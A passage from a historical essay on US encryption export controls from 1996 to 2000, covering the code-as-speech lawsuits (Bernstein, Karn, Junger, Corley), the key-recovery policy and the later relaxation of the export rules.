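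Its most specific proposal was to make products with 56-bit DES as easy to export as 40-bit ones. In return, manufacturers would give the government full technical details in confidence, including source code if necessary. They would also have to prevent users from applying DES several times to get stronger encryption. The committee reasoned that many foreign customers who distrusted 40-bit keys would accept DES, and that American intelligence would be better off if these customers bought American DES products than if they turned to foreign ones with longer keys.

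The committee thought DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only a rich and highly motivated organisation could search for the keys. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a DES key in days. But the committee had recommended raising the limit from time to time as computers improved.

### Why so few people encrypted

Supporters of the controls pointed out that few foreigners used encryption and that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was unencrypted. The National Research Council was cautious about this evidence, because few Americans used encryption either. Americans could legally use any encryption they liked, so if the controls had been the only obstacle, encryption should have been much more common in the United States than abroad. The council thought a mixture of export controls and indifference to security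 was the most likely explanation in both places.

The comparison is imperfect because the controls also weakened the encryption Americans could buy. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, describe the controls as de facto domestic controls. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans were allowed to replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not bother.

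The controls even discouraged uses of cryptography that they did not cover. Kerberos, a free system for checking the identity of computer users, could also encrypt their connections. Programs that only checked identity were exempt, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code to be safe, including the part it needed for checking identity. As far as the committee knew, nobody had obtained an official decision on whether a version of Kerberos that only checked identity would be exempt. One company removed all the cryptography from a product because it expected trouble with the export rules.

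Patents and cost do not explain much of the low use of encryption abroad. The RSA patent had no force outside the United States. DES required no licence fees, and the National Research Council considered it cheap to add to software. Cost was a serious obstacle mainly for special hardware, such as AT&T's encrypting telephone.

Poor usability is a better explanation, especially for email. The beginners who struggled with PGP in the usability study would have had the same difficulty without export controls. Many other people never tried to encrypt their email because they did not know or care that someone could read it. For these people, the controls mattered only if they delayed email programs that encrypted messages automatically.

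Web browsers are a better test of the controls because they already encrypted automatically. A customer buying a book online did not have to know that SSL existed. Bernstein states on the cr.yp.to blog that 95 per cent of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA keys, the length used in export editions. He fought the controls in court, so he is not a neutral source, but he cites the figure to show that online shopping was booming despite the weak keys. Export controls are the obvious cause of those weak keys, because the stronger version was just as easy to use once installed and customers had not chosen the weaker one for its own sake.

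This is probably the clearest effect the controls had on ordinary users. People could still encrypt their web traffic, but for several years the controls kept most of that encryption weak enough for a government to attack. It is less clear that this helped the NSA, since most of that traffic must have been things like book orders. The NSA would have gained more from a foreign official or arms dealer who used the same browser without thinking about it. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many such people there were.

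### The intelligence gained

Estimating the value of the delay would require knowing which messages the NSA read because the sender had weak encryption or none, and what it learned from them. That information remains classified. It would also require knowing whether each sender would have used stronger encryption if American companies had been free to sell it, and even the NSA could only guess at that.

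The committee members with security clearances had heard the agencies' case, so they knew more than anyone else who has published a judgement. They agreed with their colleagues that relaxing the controls was worth the risk to intelligence, and that abolishing them at once would be a mistake. This suggests that the secret benefits were real but did not outweigh everything else. They were judging the policy in 1996, however, and might have judged the controls more favourably in 1986, when few businesses needed encryption.

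A leaked 2010 presentation from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gives some idea of how much intelligence the agencies lost once strong encryption became common. The presentation, which Bernstein quotes, describes a ten-year NSA effort to break widely used Internet encryption and claims that "vast amounts" of encrypted data that the agencies had previously discarded could now be exploited. If so, for years after the controls were relaxed, the agencies could not use much of what they intercepted, as officials had feared in the 1990s. They then regained some of that access by attacking the encryption directly. Outside analysts had put the NSA's budget at about $3.6 billion a year in 1996.

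## Encryption code as speech in the courts, 1995–2003

While officials and software companies argued about whether the export controls worked, Daniel Bernstein argued in court that they were unconstitutional. He said that the source code of an encryption program was speech, so the government could not require him to get a licence to publish it. He won four rulings between 1996 and 1999, but the appeals court withdrew the most important one within five months, and the case ended in 2003 without a decision on the rules then in force. Even so, people often say that he won and that American law has treated code as protected speech ever since.

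### Snuffle and the State Department

Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, partly to criticize the export rules. The rules covered programs that hid messages but not one-way hash functions, which PGP and other programs used to check that nobody had altered a message. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could easily turn a hash function into an encryption program, and he used Snuffle to show how, as Judge Betty Fletcher recounted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

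A one-way hash function turns its input into a number from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. As a simplified example, suppose the Chicago and Paris offices share the secret key 9, and the hash of 9 is 6. Chicago adds 6 to its price of 4 and sends 10. Paris calculates the same hash and subtracts it to get 4. The competitor may know the hash function, but he cannot calculate the 6 without the key. To get a new number to add to the next price, Chicago hashes the key together with what it has already sent. Bernstein's source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

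In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the Munitions List covered his academic paper on Snuffle and two source files, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. In August the department replied that Snuffle was a defence article and that he needed a licence to export it. It added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might not fall under its control, and told him to submit any such product separately. The reply did not make clear whether it covered the paper. After months of arguing by letter, Bernstein asked again in July 1993, listing five items separately. The department's answers changed over three years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

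| Item | August 1992 | October 1993 | June 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two source code files | Defence article | Defence article | Defence article |
| Academic paper | Unclear | Defence article | Apparently not controlled |
| English description of how to use Snuffle | Not submitted | Defence article | Technical data |
| English instructions for programming Snuffle | Not submitted | Defence article | Technical data |

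Bernstein sued in February 1995, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The letter of June 1995 came only after he had sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel sealed the exhibits to his complaint because the export rules forbade his lawyers to distribute them, as the EFF notes in its list of court papers. In a passage that Froomkin (1996) sent to a mailing list, Patel later called it "disquieting" that the government had apparently classed the paper as a defence article for nearly two years.

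### Judge Patel's rulings

The government asked Patel to dismiss the suit. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment did not cover Snuffle's source code because the code was a tool for encrypting messages, not a language for expressing them, according to the Mercury News' *Encryption code is speech, judge rules* (1996). Patel refused in April 1996, saying she could find "no meaningful difference" between a computer language and German or French. The EFF announced that no American court had previously held source code to be speech under the First Amendment, although courts had treated software as speech in copyright cases. The ruling allowed the suit to continue but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

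She decided that in December 1996. The issue was prior restraint, which means a rule that stops speech before publication. Judges are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed afterwards. The government cannot punish a publisher until it has won at trial, but a licensing official can silence him by doing nothing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court had set out three safeguards for such systems:

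- Officials must decide within a short, fixed time.
- Courts must be able to review a refusal promptly.
- The censor must go to court and justify the refusal, so that the speaker does not have to prove his right to speak.

Patel found that the State Department's system failed "on every count". It had no deadline, no court could review a refusal, and officials never had to justify one. The government argued that it was protecting national security, not trying to suppress ideas. She answered that its motive did not settle the matter, because an official with unlimited discretion can block or delay speech for any reason. In the Pentagon Papers case, which concerned a secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers had obtained, most Supreme Court justices had thought national security alone too vague a reason to stop publication.

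Between 1978 and 1984, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had written three long memoranda on the rules for technical data, each concluding that the rules violated the First Amendment where they covered academic and scientific speech. Patel was inclined to agree, but the appeals court's decision in *Edler* bound her, so she set those rules aside only where they concerned encryption. She also declined to adopt Bernstein's argument that the First Amendment includes a right to speak confidentially. In her view, the First Amendment protected Snuffle because the source code was itself speech, regardless of what Snuffle could do for someone else's privacy.

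By then the government was moving control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. He was about to teach a cryptography course at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In January 1997 the government agreed not to penalise him for teaching it, or for giving his students software through a website accessible only from the university's network. In March the two sides amended the agreement to allow access from a student dormitory's network too.

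Patel struck down the new rules too, in her 1997 *Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Commerce Department exempted printed source code but controlled the same code in electronic form. She wrote that this distinction "makes little or no sense and is untenable", in a passage quoted by the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Her injunction barred the government from interfering with anyone who used, discussed or published Bernstein's programs, the journalist Declan McCullagh reported.

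The injunction barely took effect. On 9 September Patel narrowed it for the duration of the appeal, allowing Bernstein to post Snuffle and its updates but no other programs. The government argued that even this would damage national security. On 22 September the appeals court suspended the whole injunction without giving a reason.

### The book and the disk

A judge in Washington had reached the opposite result three weeks before Patel's first ruling, in a case brought by Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm. Karn had set out to make the difference between paper and disk as plain as possible. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several strong ciphers. He also asked about a floppy disk of the same code. The department decided that he could export the book but needed a licence for the disk, the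 same distinction that Zimmermann's printed edition of PGP relied on. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He was willing to assume that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk, but he thought the important question was why the government had restricted it. Officials almost always lose if they restrict speech because they dislike its ideas, but courts apply a less strict test, from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), if they have some other reason. David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government wanted to keep the draft running and had not punished him for his opinion. Under this test, the government must have the power to make the rule, and the rule must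 advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

Richey readily upheld the export restriction on the disk. The government feared that computer-readable code would help foreign targets hide their communications, and nothing suggested that this concern was insincere. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the Internet or the book. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it. He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

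Richey's answer to Karn's point about foreigners is the weakest part of his opinion, because a court that will not ask whether a restriction achieves anything cannot really test whether it goes further than necessary. His treatment of the disk was more reasonable than it sounds, since turning paper into usable source code was slow work for the volunteers who scanned PGP 5.0. But they had thousands of pages to correct, and a typist could have copied one of Schneier's ciphers in much less time.

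Another difference is that Richey examined the government's reasons for the licensing system, while Patel examined how much discretion it gave officials. The system could pass Richey's test if the government's reason was honest, even if an official could leave an application unanswered for years.

Karn appealed, but control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. The D.C. Circuit's *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) sent the case back to the lower court without deciding the constitutional issues. Richey died in March 1997, and a new judge agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence, according to Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case - Detailed History* (1999). The government relaxed the new regulations before that judge could rule on them, and Karn let the court dismiss his suit as moot, without any appeals court having decided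 whether Richey was right. Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

### The appeals court's reasoning

In December 1997, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the government's appeal against Patel's ruling. They upheld the ruling by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. Fletcher wrote the opinion, Myron Bright joined it with reservations, and Thomas Nelson dissented.

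Fletcher first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing system or only its treatment of him. The Supreme Court had dealt with this question in 1988, when a newspaper challenged an ordinance in Lakewood, Ohio, that let the mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year has a reason to avoid criticizing him, even if he never refuses. The Court therefore allows people to challenge a whole licensing system, without first applying for a licence, if the system gives officials wide discretion and is closely enough connected with expression.

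Commerce officials clearly had discretion, since they could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no further guidance. Fletcher also had evidence of self-censorship from the National Research Council, which had reported that companies avoided criticising the controls in public because they depended on the officials who would decide their next application.

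It was harder to show that source code was expression. Fletcher began with how programmers use it. A computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. But programmers can read source code, and cryptographers use it to state their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Other cryptographers can then compile the code and test whether the method is secure.

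Hal Abelson, the MIT professor, had given the court the example of an ancient method for finding square roots. To find the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess of 1, divides 2 by the guess, and averages the result with the guess, which gives 1.5. Repeating the step gives about 1.4167 and then 1.414216, which is about two millionths too high. Abelson wrote out the method in English and then in the programming language Lisp, and a reader who knows Lisp learns the same thing from either version.

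The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used code in this way. It argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer without telling its user anything, and that the rules were aimed only at this function. Fletcher replied that source code has to be compiled before it controls anything. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop" of function cancels the protection the text would otherwise have. She added in a footnote that if function settled the matter, the Supreme Court would have begun by asking whether O'Brien's burning draft card had kept him warm. She also pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, which would hardly give the government the power to license speech.

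The government also compared the export rules to general laws that sometimes affect speech. A city can require a building permit for a printing plant, and a vindictive official could withhold one to punish a newspaper. But newspapers rarely need building permits, whereas the export rules required cryptographers to seek permission whenever they wanted to publish code electronically.

Fletcher decided that Bernstein could challenge the whole system, then compared it with the *Freedman* safeguards. If a professor applied for a licence to post a program, the Commerce Department had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. If the department refused, the professor could appeal to an official who only had to answer "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The rules therefore lacked the first two safeguards, so Fletcher did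 not need to consider whether the government also had to bear the burden of going to court.

The decision was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and neither side had given the court evidence about how cryptographers might use it to express ideas. (Lawyers now face a similar question about the weights of AI models.) Under her ruling, the government could still stop someone from publishing code if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country, but the government had not claimed that Snuffle would.

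The order that the court upheld covered object code, although the court had not decided whether object code was speech. Patel had declared the rules invalid for encryption software, devices and technology wherever they restricted what Bernstein published. The government asked the court to keep the rules on devices and object code. Fletcher agreed that these were separate subjects, but the regulations were so intertwined that she would have had to rewrite them line by line, which she thought was a job for the executive.

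### The dissent and the concurrence

Nelson accepted that Bernstein used source code to express ideas, but thought this use was unusual. Most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret, and few of them can understand it. Nelson therefore saw exporting code as conduct, like supplying a tool, and not as something people commonly do to communicate. The rules covered encryption hardware as well as software but did not cover printed articles, which suggested to him that they were aimed at the tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

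He drew support from *Junger v. Daley*, an Ohio case in which Judge James Gwin had ruled for the government in July 1998. Gwin wrote that people overwhelmingly export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". He expressly disagreed with Patel's ruling, as the law firm Venable (1998) told the court hearing Karn's case.

Fletcher answered that Nelson had no evidence for his view of how people use source code. Bernstein had filed statements from many experts, and the government had filed nothing to contradict them. The government had said it would control encryption software because of what the software did, regardless of any ideas the exporter wanted to convey.

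PGP's history partly supports both judges. Thousands of people used the program, and few can have read its source code, as Nelson would have expected. But a group of foreign programmers did read it and replaced its insecure cipher with a sound one, the kind of exchange Fletcher wanted to protect. Her argument is stronger against a licensing system with no limits, because officials could have used their discretion against the few people who published code as research. Nelson's argument would matter more if Congress had written a precise rule with deadlines and court review.

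Bright cast the deciding vote. He joined Fletcher because source code is a means of communication between programmers, but he recognised "the validity of Judge Nelson's view" that source code controls computers and in that respect has no First Amendment protection. He suggested the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

### How the decision disappeared

In June 1999 the government asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel. On 30 September the court agreed and withdrew its May opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The larger panel was due to hear arguments in March 2000, but in January the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people publish most encryption source code online without applying for a licence. On 11 April the court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it.

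No judge has to follow a withdrawn opinion, even in the Ninth Circuit. Patel's rulings remain in the law reports, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. Accounts of the case often leave out the withdrawal. The EFF's summary, for example, ends with the appeals court striking down the rules. In June 2000 even Karn wrote that two appeals courts had held that the First Amendment protects source code, although one of them had withdrawn its opinion nine months earlier.

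Bernstein continued the suit because he thought the relaxed rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002 the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, assured Patel that regulators did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers did not need licences. Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) reports that Patel relied on these assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003. She wrote that he could return if he ever faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the ruling to 8 July and describes it as a finding that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the suit. After more than eight years Bernstein could publish his work, but his protection depended on the relaxed rules and the government lawyer's assurances.

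### Junger and Corley

The decisions that lasted came from other courts. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export his textbook but needed a licence for the programs. After Gwin ruled against him, he appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

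In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court also said that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. Like Richey, it chose the *O'Brien* test, but it demanded more evidence from the government, which would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that the restriction would reduce it. The export rules had changed three months earlier, so the court sent the case back to Gwin without deciding whether they met this standard.

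In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the courts applied a similar test to a program in wide use. Film studios scrambled their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, and a program called DeCSS removed the scrambling. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on its website in November 1999. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for defeating such protection. Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios after considering the *Bernstein*, *Karn* and *Junger* cases, according to a post on a cryptography mailing list that summarized his first opinion. Karn replied on the list that it was one of the "sloppiest" opinions he had read in a long time.

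The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld Kaplan's final order in November 2001. It agreed with Corley that code is speech, and did not limit this to source code. It said a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, though few people could read it. But DeCSS also performed a function. A recipe produces nothing until someone reads it and decides to follow it, whereas a person who understands nothing about DeCSS can use it to unscramble a film with a few clicks. Because the law targeted that function and not any idea in the code, the court applied the less strict test. It found that preventing the copying of films was a substantial interest and that the order did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Corley had to take the program down and could not knowingly link to copies elsewhere.

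*Corley* gives the government more room than *Junger* because it upheld a ban on publishing code. But it does not answer Bernstein's main objection, because the copyright law did not require anyone to seek permission before publishing. Congress wrote the ban and a judge applied it after hearing evidence from both sides, so no official could silence a programmer by ignoring a license application.

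None of these four cases reached the Supreme Court. The surviving rule, which binds courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits, is that code is speech, but the government may restrict it because of what it does if the restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. A restriction aimed at the ideas in code still faces the strict test. The cases left no binding decision on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

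## How the controls were given up, 1996–2000

The Clinton administration relaxed the export rules in steps while the court cases were still going on. At first it allowed companies to export stronger encryption on the condition that they helped build a system that let officials decrypt messages. By the end of 1998 the administration had dropped that condition, and in January 2000 it opened nearly all private markets to encryption of any strength.

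| Date of rule | What companies could export | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1996 | Products with key recovery | Review of the product, and an approved organisation to hold the keys |
| 30 December 1996 | 56-bit products without key recovery | Review of the product, and a plan to develop or sell key recovery |
| 22 September 1998 | Any key length, to banks in listed countries | Review of the product |
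| 31 December 1998 | 56-bit products, to almost any customer | Review of the product |
| 31 December 1998 | Any key length, to insurers, health organisations and online shops in listed countries | Review of the product |
| 14 January 2000 | Any key length, to almost any customer except a government | Review of the product |

None of these permissions covered Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, which the United States listed as supporters of terrorism.

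### From key escrow to key recovery

After the Clipper chip failed to sell, the administration looked for a version of escrow that would work in software and that customers might accept. Kehl and colleagues describe the plans that followed, in which a government-certified third party would hold the keys. On 12 July 1996 the White House announced that "trusted private sector parties" could hold them, and that customers could get their own keys back from these parties. The administration now preferred to call this "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed the scheme as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys.

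Businesses did have some need for spare keys. If an accountant left without telling anyone the encryption key to the annual accounts, the company would need a copy. But it could keep that copy in its own safe, and it didn't need one for telephone calls, because the caller could ring again. The police wanted access to calls and messages as well as files, without the owner finding out.

In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to key recovery. Eleven firms, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed the Key Recovery Alliance that month, and it grew to more than fifty. Officials cited it as proof of commercial demand, but it was weak proof because members stood to gain an immediate export concession. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery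 was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later recalled that some members had wanted to help and others had not wanted to refuse the government.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. The White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) confirmed that encryption designed for military use stayed under State Department control.

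Companies had good reasons to prefer Commerce, which normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) removed that requirement for encryption, letting the Commerce Secretary choose whether to take foreign competition into account. Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that arguing the facts in public or in court would expose secrets.

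Clinton also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that reviewed export licences, and directed officials to control encryption software because of what it did, regardless of any information it contained. Government lawyers were making the same argument against Bernstein. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group with industry funding, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that international communications would remain vulnerable, because the dominant American manufacturers still had to obey the export rules.

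Six weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration set out the details in a rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule still allowed the export of mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a review of about a week. For stronger products, the bureau created a licence exception, a standing permission that spares the exporter from applying for each sale.

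Suppose the Chicago company made an accounting program that used DES, with its 56-bit key. To sell it in Paris, the company had to submit the program for review, along with a detailed two-year plan for developing or marketing key recovery. Officials would look at how much research it intended to do and how soon it would name an organisation to hold the keys. Permission lasted six months, and renewal depended on reaching the milestones in the plan. The permission would expire at the end of 1998, but the company could still support existing customers and sell them a limited number of extra copies.

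A product with key recovery built in had no such time limit. Its maker had to name a key holder acceptable to the bureau, and could hold the keys itself if it met the bureau's security requirements. Because hardly any suitable organisations existed yet, the bureau was prepared to approve some products before their makers had named a key holder, and to give them until 31 December 1998 to do so.

The bureau also reserved the right to restrict printed source code that a scanner could read, but PGP Inc. exported its 12 volumes the following summer.

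### The cryptographers' report

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie, Ron Rivest and Matt Blaze, examined what key recovery would require in practice. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) did not address whether the police ought to have access. The CDT coordinated the study.

They warned first that storing many companies' keys in one place would create a new target. A thief who wants the keys of 10,000 companies has to break into each company if they keep their own, but if one organisation holds them all, he only has to break in once or bribe one employee. A stronger cipher would not stop him, because he would have the keys.

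A worldwide system would also be more complex than Clipper, which had needed only two agencies in one country to handle demands for keys. It would need many key holders, serving police forces under different laws. A key holder in Paris that received an urgent demand from police in Chicago would have to establish, quickly and secretly, that the demand was genuine, that the officer had legal authority and that French law allowed it to comply. Checking too little could give a company's secrets to an impostor, while checking too much could delay a real investigation. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" described building such a system securely as "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field".

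The system would require manufacturers to redesign their products and key holders to keep trained staff on duty. Customers would pay for both, though the police would never investigate most of them. The paper gave no estimate of the total cost because no government had specified the system in enough detail.

The government mostly answered that key recovery was a reasonable compromise. Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a House subcommittee that September that a consensus for it was emerging "throughout much of the world" (Litt 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*). William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, had addressed the technical side in March, before the report came out. He drew on the agency's expertise to support the policy and cited the Defense Department's own key management system (Crowell 1997, *Prepared Statement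 of William P Crowell*).

Phil Karn, the engineer who had sued over the floppy disk, replied to Crowell in *Before the House Judiciary Committee*. He wrote that if the department really kept all the private keys for its classified messages in one place, a traitor could steal them all at once. He mentioned Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, and an earlier spy ring that had sold American cryptographic keys for small sums. He also noted that Crowell had not claimed the system protected classified messages. NSA employees had reportedly said the government left key recovery out of classified systems because of "the obvious risks".

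When Abelson, Anderson and colleagues reissued *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1998), they said that nobody had given them a substantive technical response. Jim Dempsey, then at the CDT, thought the report had stopped officials from saying "we know what we're doing. Trust us." Jarvis and Martin doubt that it mattered much, because policymakers could accept that key recovery added a risk and still think the access worth having. The timing partly supports them, since the bureau went on requiring key-recovery plans for another 19 months.

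### Congress and the threat of domestic controls

Members of Congress introduced several bills to free encryption exports, the best known of which was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. Its supporters increasingly presented it as help for American business as well as a defence of privacy. Dempsey recalled that some of industry's strongest supporters in Congress came from rural areas and expected the Internet to give their constituents information they had lacked because of distance.

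The FBI wanted stricter controls. On 3 September 1997, the day before Litt testified against the SAFE bill, its director, Louis Freeh, raised the possibility of requiring key recovery in every encryption product made in or imported into the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The administration had repeatedly promised that key recovery would be voluntary. Clipper's critics had feared a ban on other encryption since 1993, and Freeh's remarks made that fear seem less far-fetched. Congress never passed such a requirement.

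Congress never passed the SAFE bill either. By 1999 five House committees had amended it, and their versions partly contradicted one another, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members had many interests to reconcile. Witnesses at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *H.R. 850, The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) included Freeh, the Commerce Department's William Reinsch, a manager from the network equipment maker Cisco, and an executive from Baltimore Technologies, the foreign company that had built a business on the weak encryption in American exports.

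### Foreign governments

Key recovery depended on other governments requiring it too. If Germany did not, a customer who didn't want key recovery could buy a German product without it, and American police would have no German key holder to ask for the key.

The administration sought support at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 29 mostly rich countries. Jarvis and Martin report that France backed the American position, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds. Britain was in favour until the Labour government that took office in 1997 backed away. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, says that the OECD "explicitly rejected" access to keys, while Jarvis and Martin say only that its principles did not explicitly support escrow. By October 1997, when the European Commission warned that people who feared monitoring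 might stay off the Internet, there was little sign of the consensus Litt had said was emerging.

The United States had more success with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some thirty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. The arrangement had exempted mass-market software, including encryption. In December 1998 its members replaced the exemption for encryption with a narrower one for mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This loosened American rules, which had been stricter than the arrangement required. Countries that had relied on the old exemption were now supposed, at least formally, to control mass-market encryption with longer keys. A 64-bit key takes 256 times as long to find as a 56-bit one, which would have deterred a private group but not necessarily a rich government.

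### The rules of 1998 and 2000

The administration next made exceptions for customers it considered safe. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) allowed banks in listed countries to receive encryption of any key length. At the end of the year, the bureau's *Encryption Items* (1998) extended this to insurers, health organisations and online shops. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive such encryption almost anywhere. The bureau also stopped asking exporters of 56-bit products for key-recovery plans, but this concession had lost much of its value because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken DES, which uses 56-bit keys, a few months earlier.

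These exceptions were awkward because they depended on what the customer did with the software. A Paris bookshop could use a 128-bit American program to take orders and credit card numbers, but not to send its staff's general messages. Hospitals qualified, but a foreign drug manufacturer had to apply for a licence, which officials would consider case by case.

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop most of these distinctions. It kept a technical review before a product went on sale, reports after some exports, and control over sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January. The Chicago company could now sell a 128-bit accounting program to any bank, shop or drug manufacturer in Paris. It could ship the program 30 days after filing a complete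 request for review, unless the bureau told it to wait. If the bureau had already reviewed a weaker version, the company only had to send a letter certifying that nothing but the key length had changed.

To sell to a government customer such as the French tax office, the company needed a licence unless the program counted as a retail product, which depended on how widely and by what means it was sold and how much support it needed. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and private customers in the European Union and eight other countries, along with the 30-day wait.

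Anyone could publish source code online without a review if they emailed the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of publication. The bureau would not treat posting code publicly as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. Under these rules, Phil Zimmermann would have needed to send only one email to release PGP, and he could have helped foreign programmers improve it without a licence.

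### What remained

The government kept the framework of control. Exporters still had to submit many products for review, and some had to report their sales. The embargoes also stayed in force, and in 2000 they also covered Serbia and the parts of Afghanistan under the Taliban.

Later rules reduced the paperwork further. In 2008 the export bureau, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, abolished the old licence exception for key recovery because it was obsolete, and ended several notification duties. Officials estimated in the Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) that the rule would cut the public's paperwork by 9 per cent, or about $14,000 a year, which implies a total of roughly $155,000 a year. That is tiny for the American software industry, though it presumably leaves out lawyers' fees and delayed sales. The Commerce, State and Defense departments continued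 to review the controls. When the bureau revised the rules again in 2010, encryption items still formally needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and exporters relied on exceptions to avoid applying for one.

### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin tried to rank the causes by interviewing people who had taken part. They approached 55 and interviewed 11 in early 2021. They asked why the government abandoned key escrow, which they say happened around late 1997, so their answer does not fully explain why it freed most exports two years later.

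McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" in the decision to give up the controls, and Dorothy Denning, Clipper's best-known defender, gave it perhaps the largest role. Reinsch thought there were several causes, but he remembered everyone understanding that key recovery could not work if companies did not want to make it. Only Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed; he considered the court rulings the "main driver", in combination with wider public anger over privacy.

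Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier cannot settle the matter, and none of the eleven had held office at the FBI. But McConnell was in a position to hear the different agencies' arguments, and he had no obvious reason to flatter the software companies.

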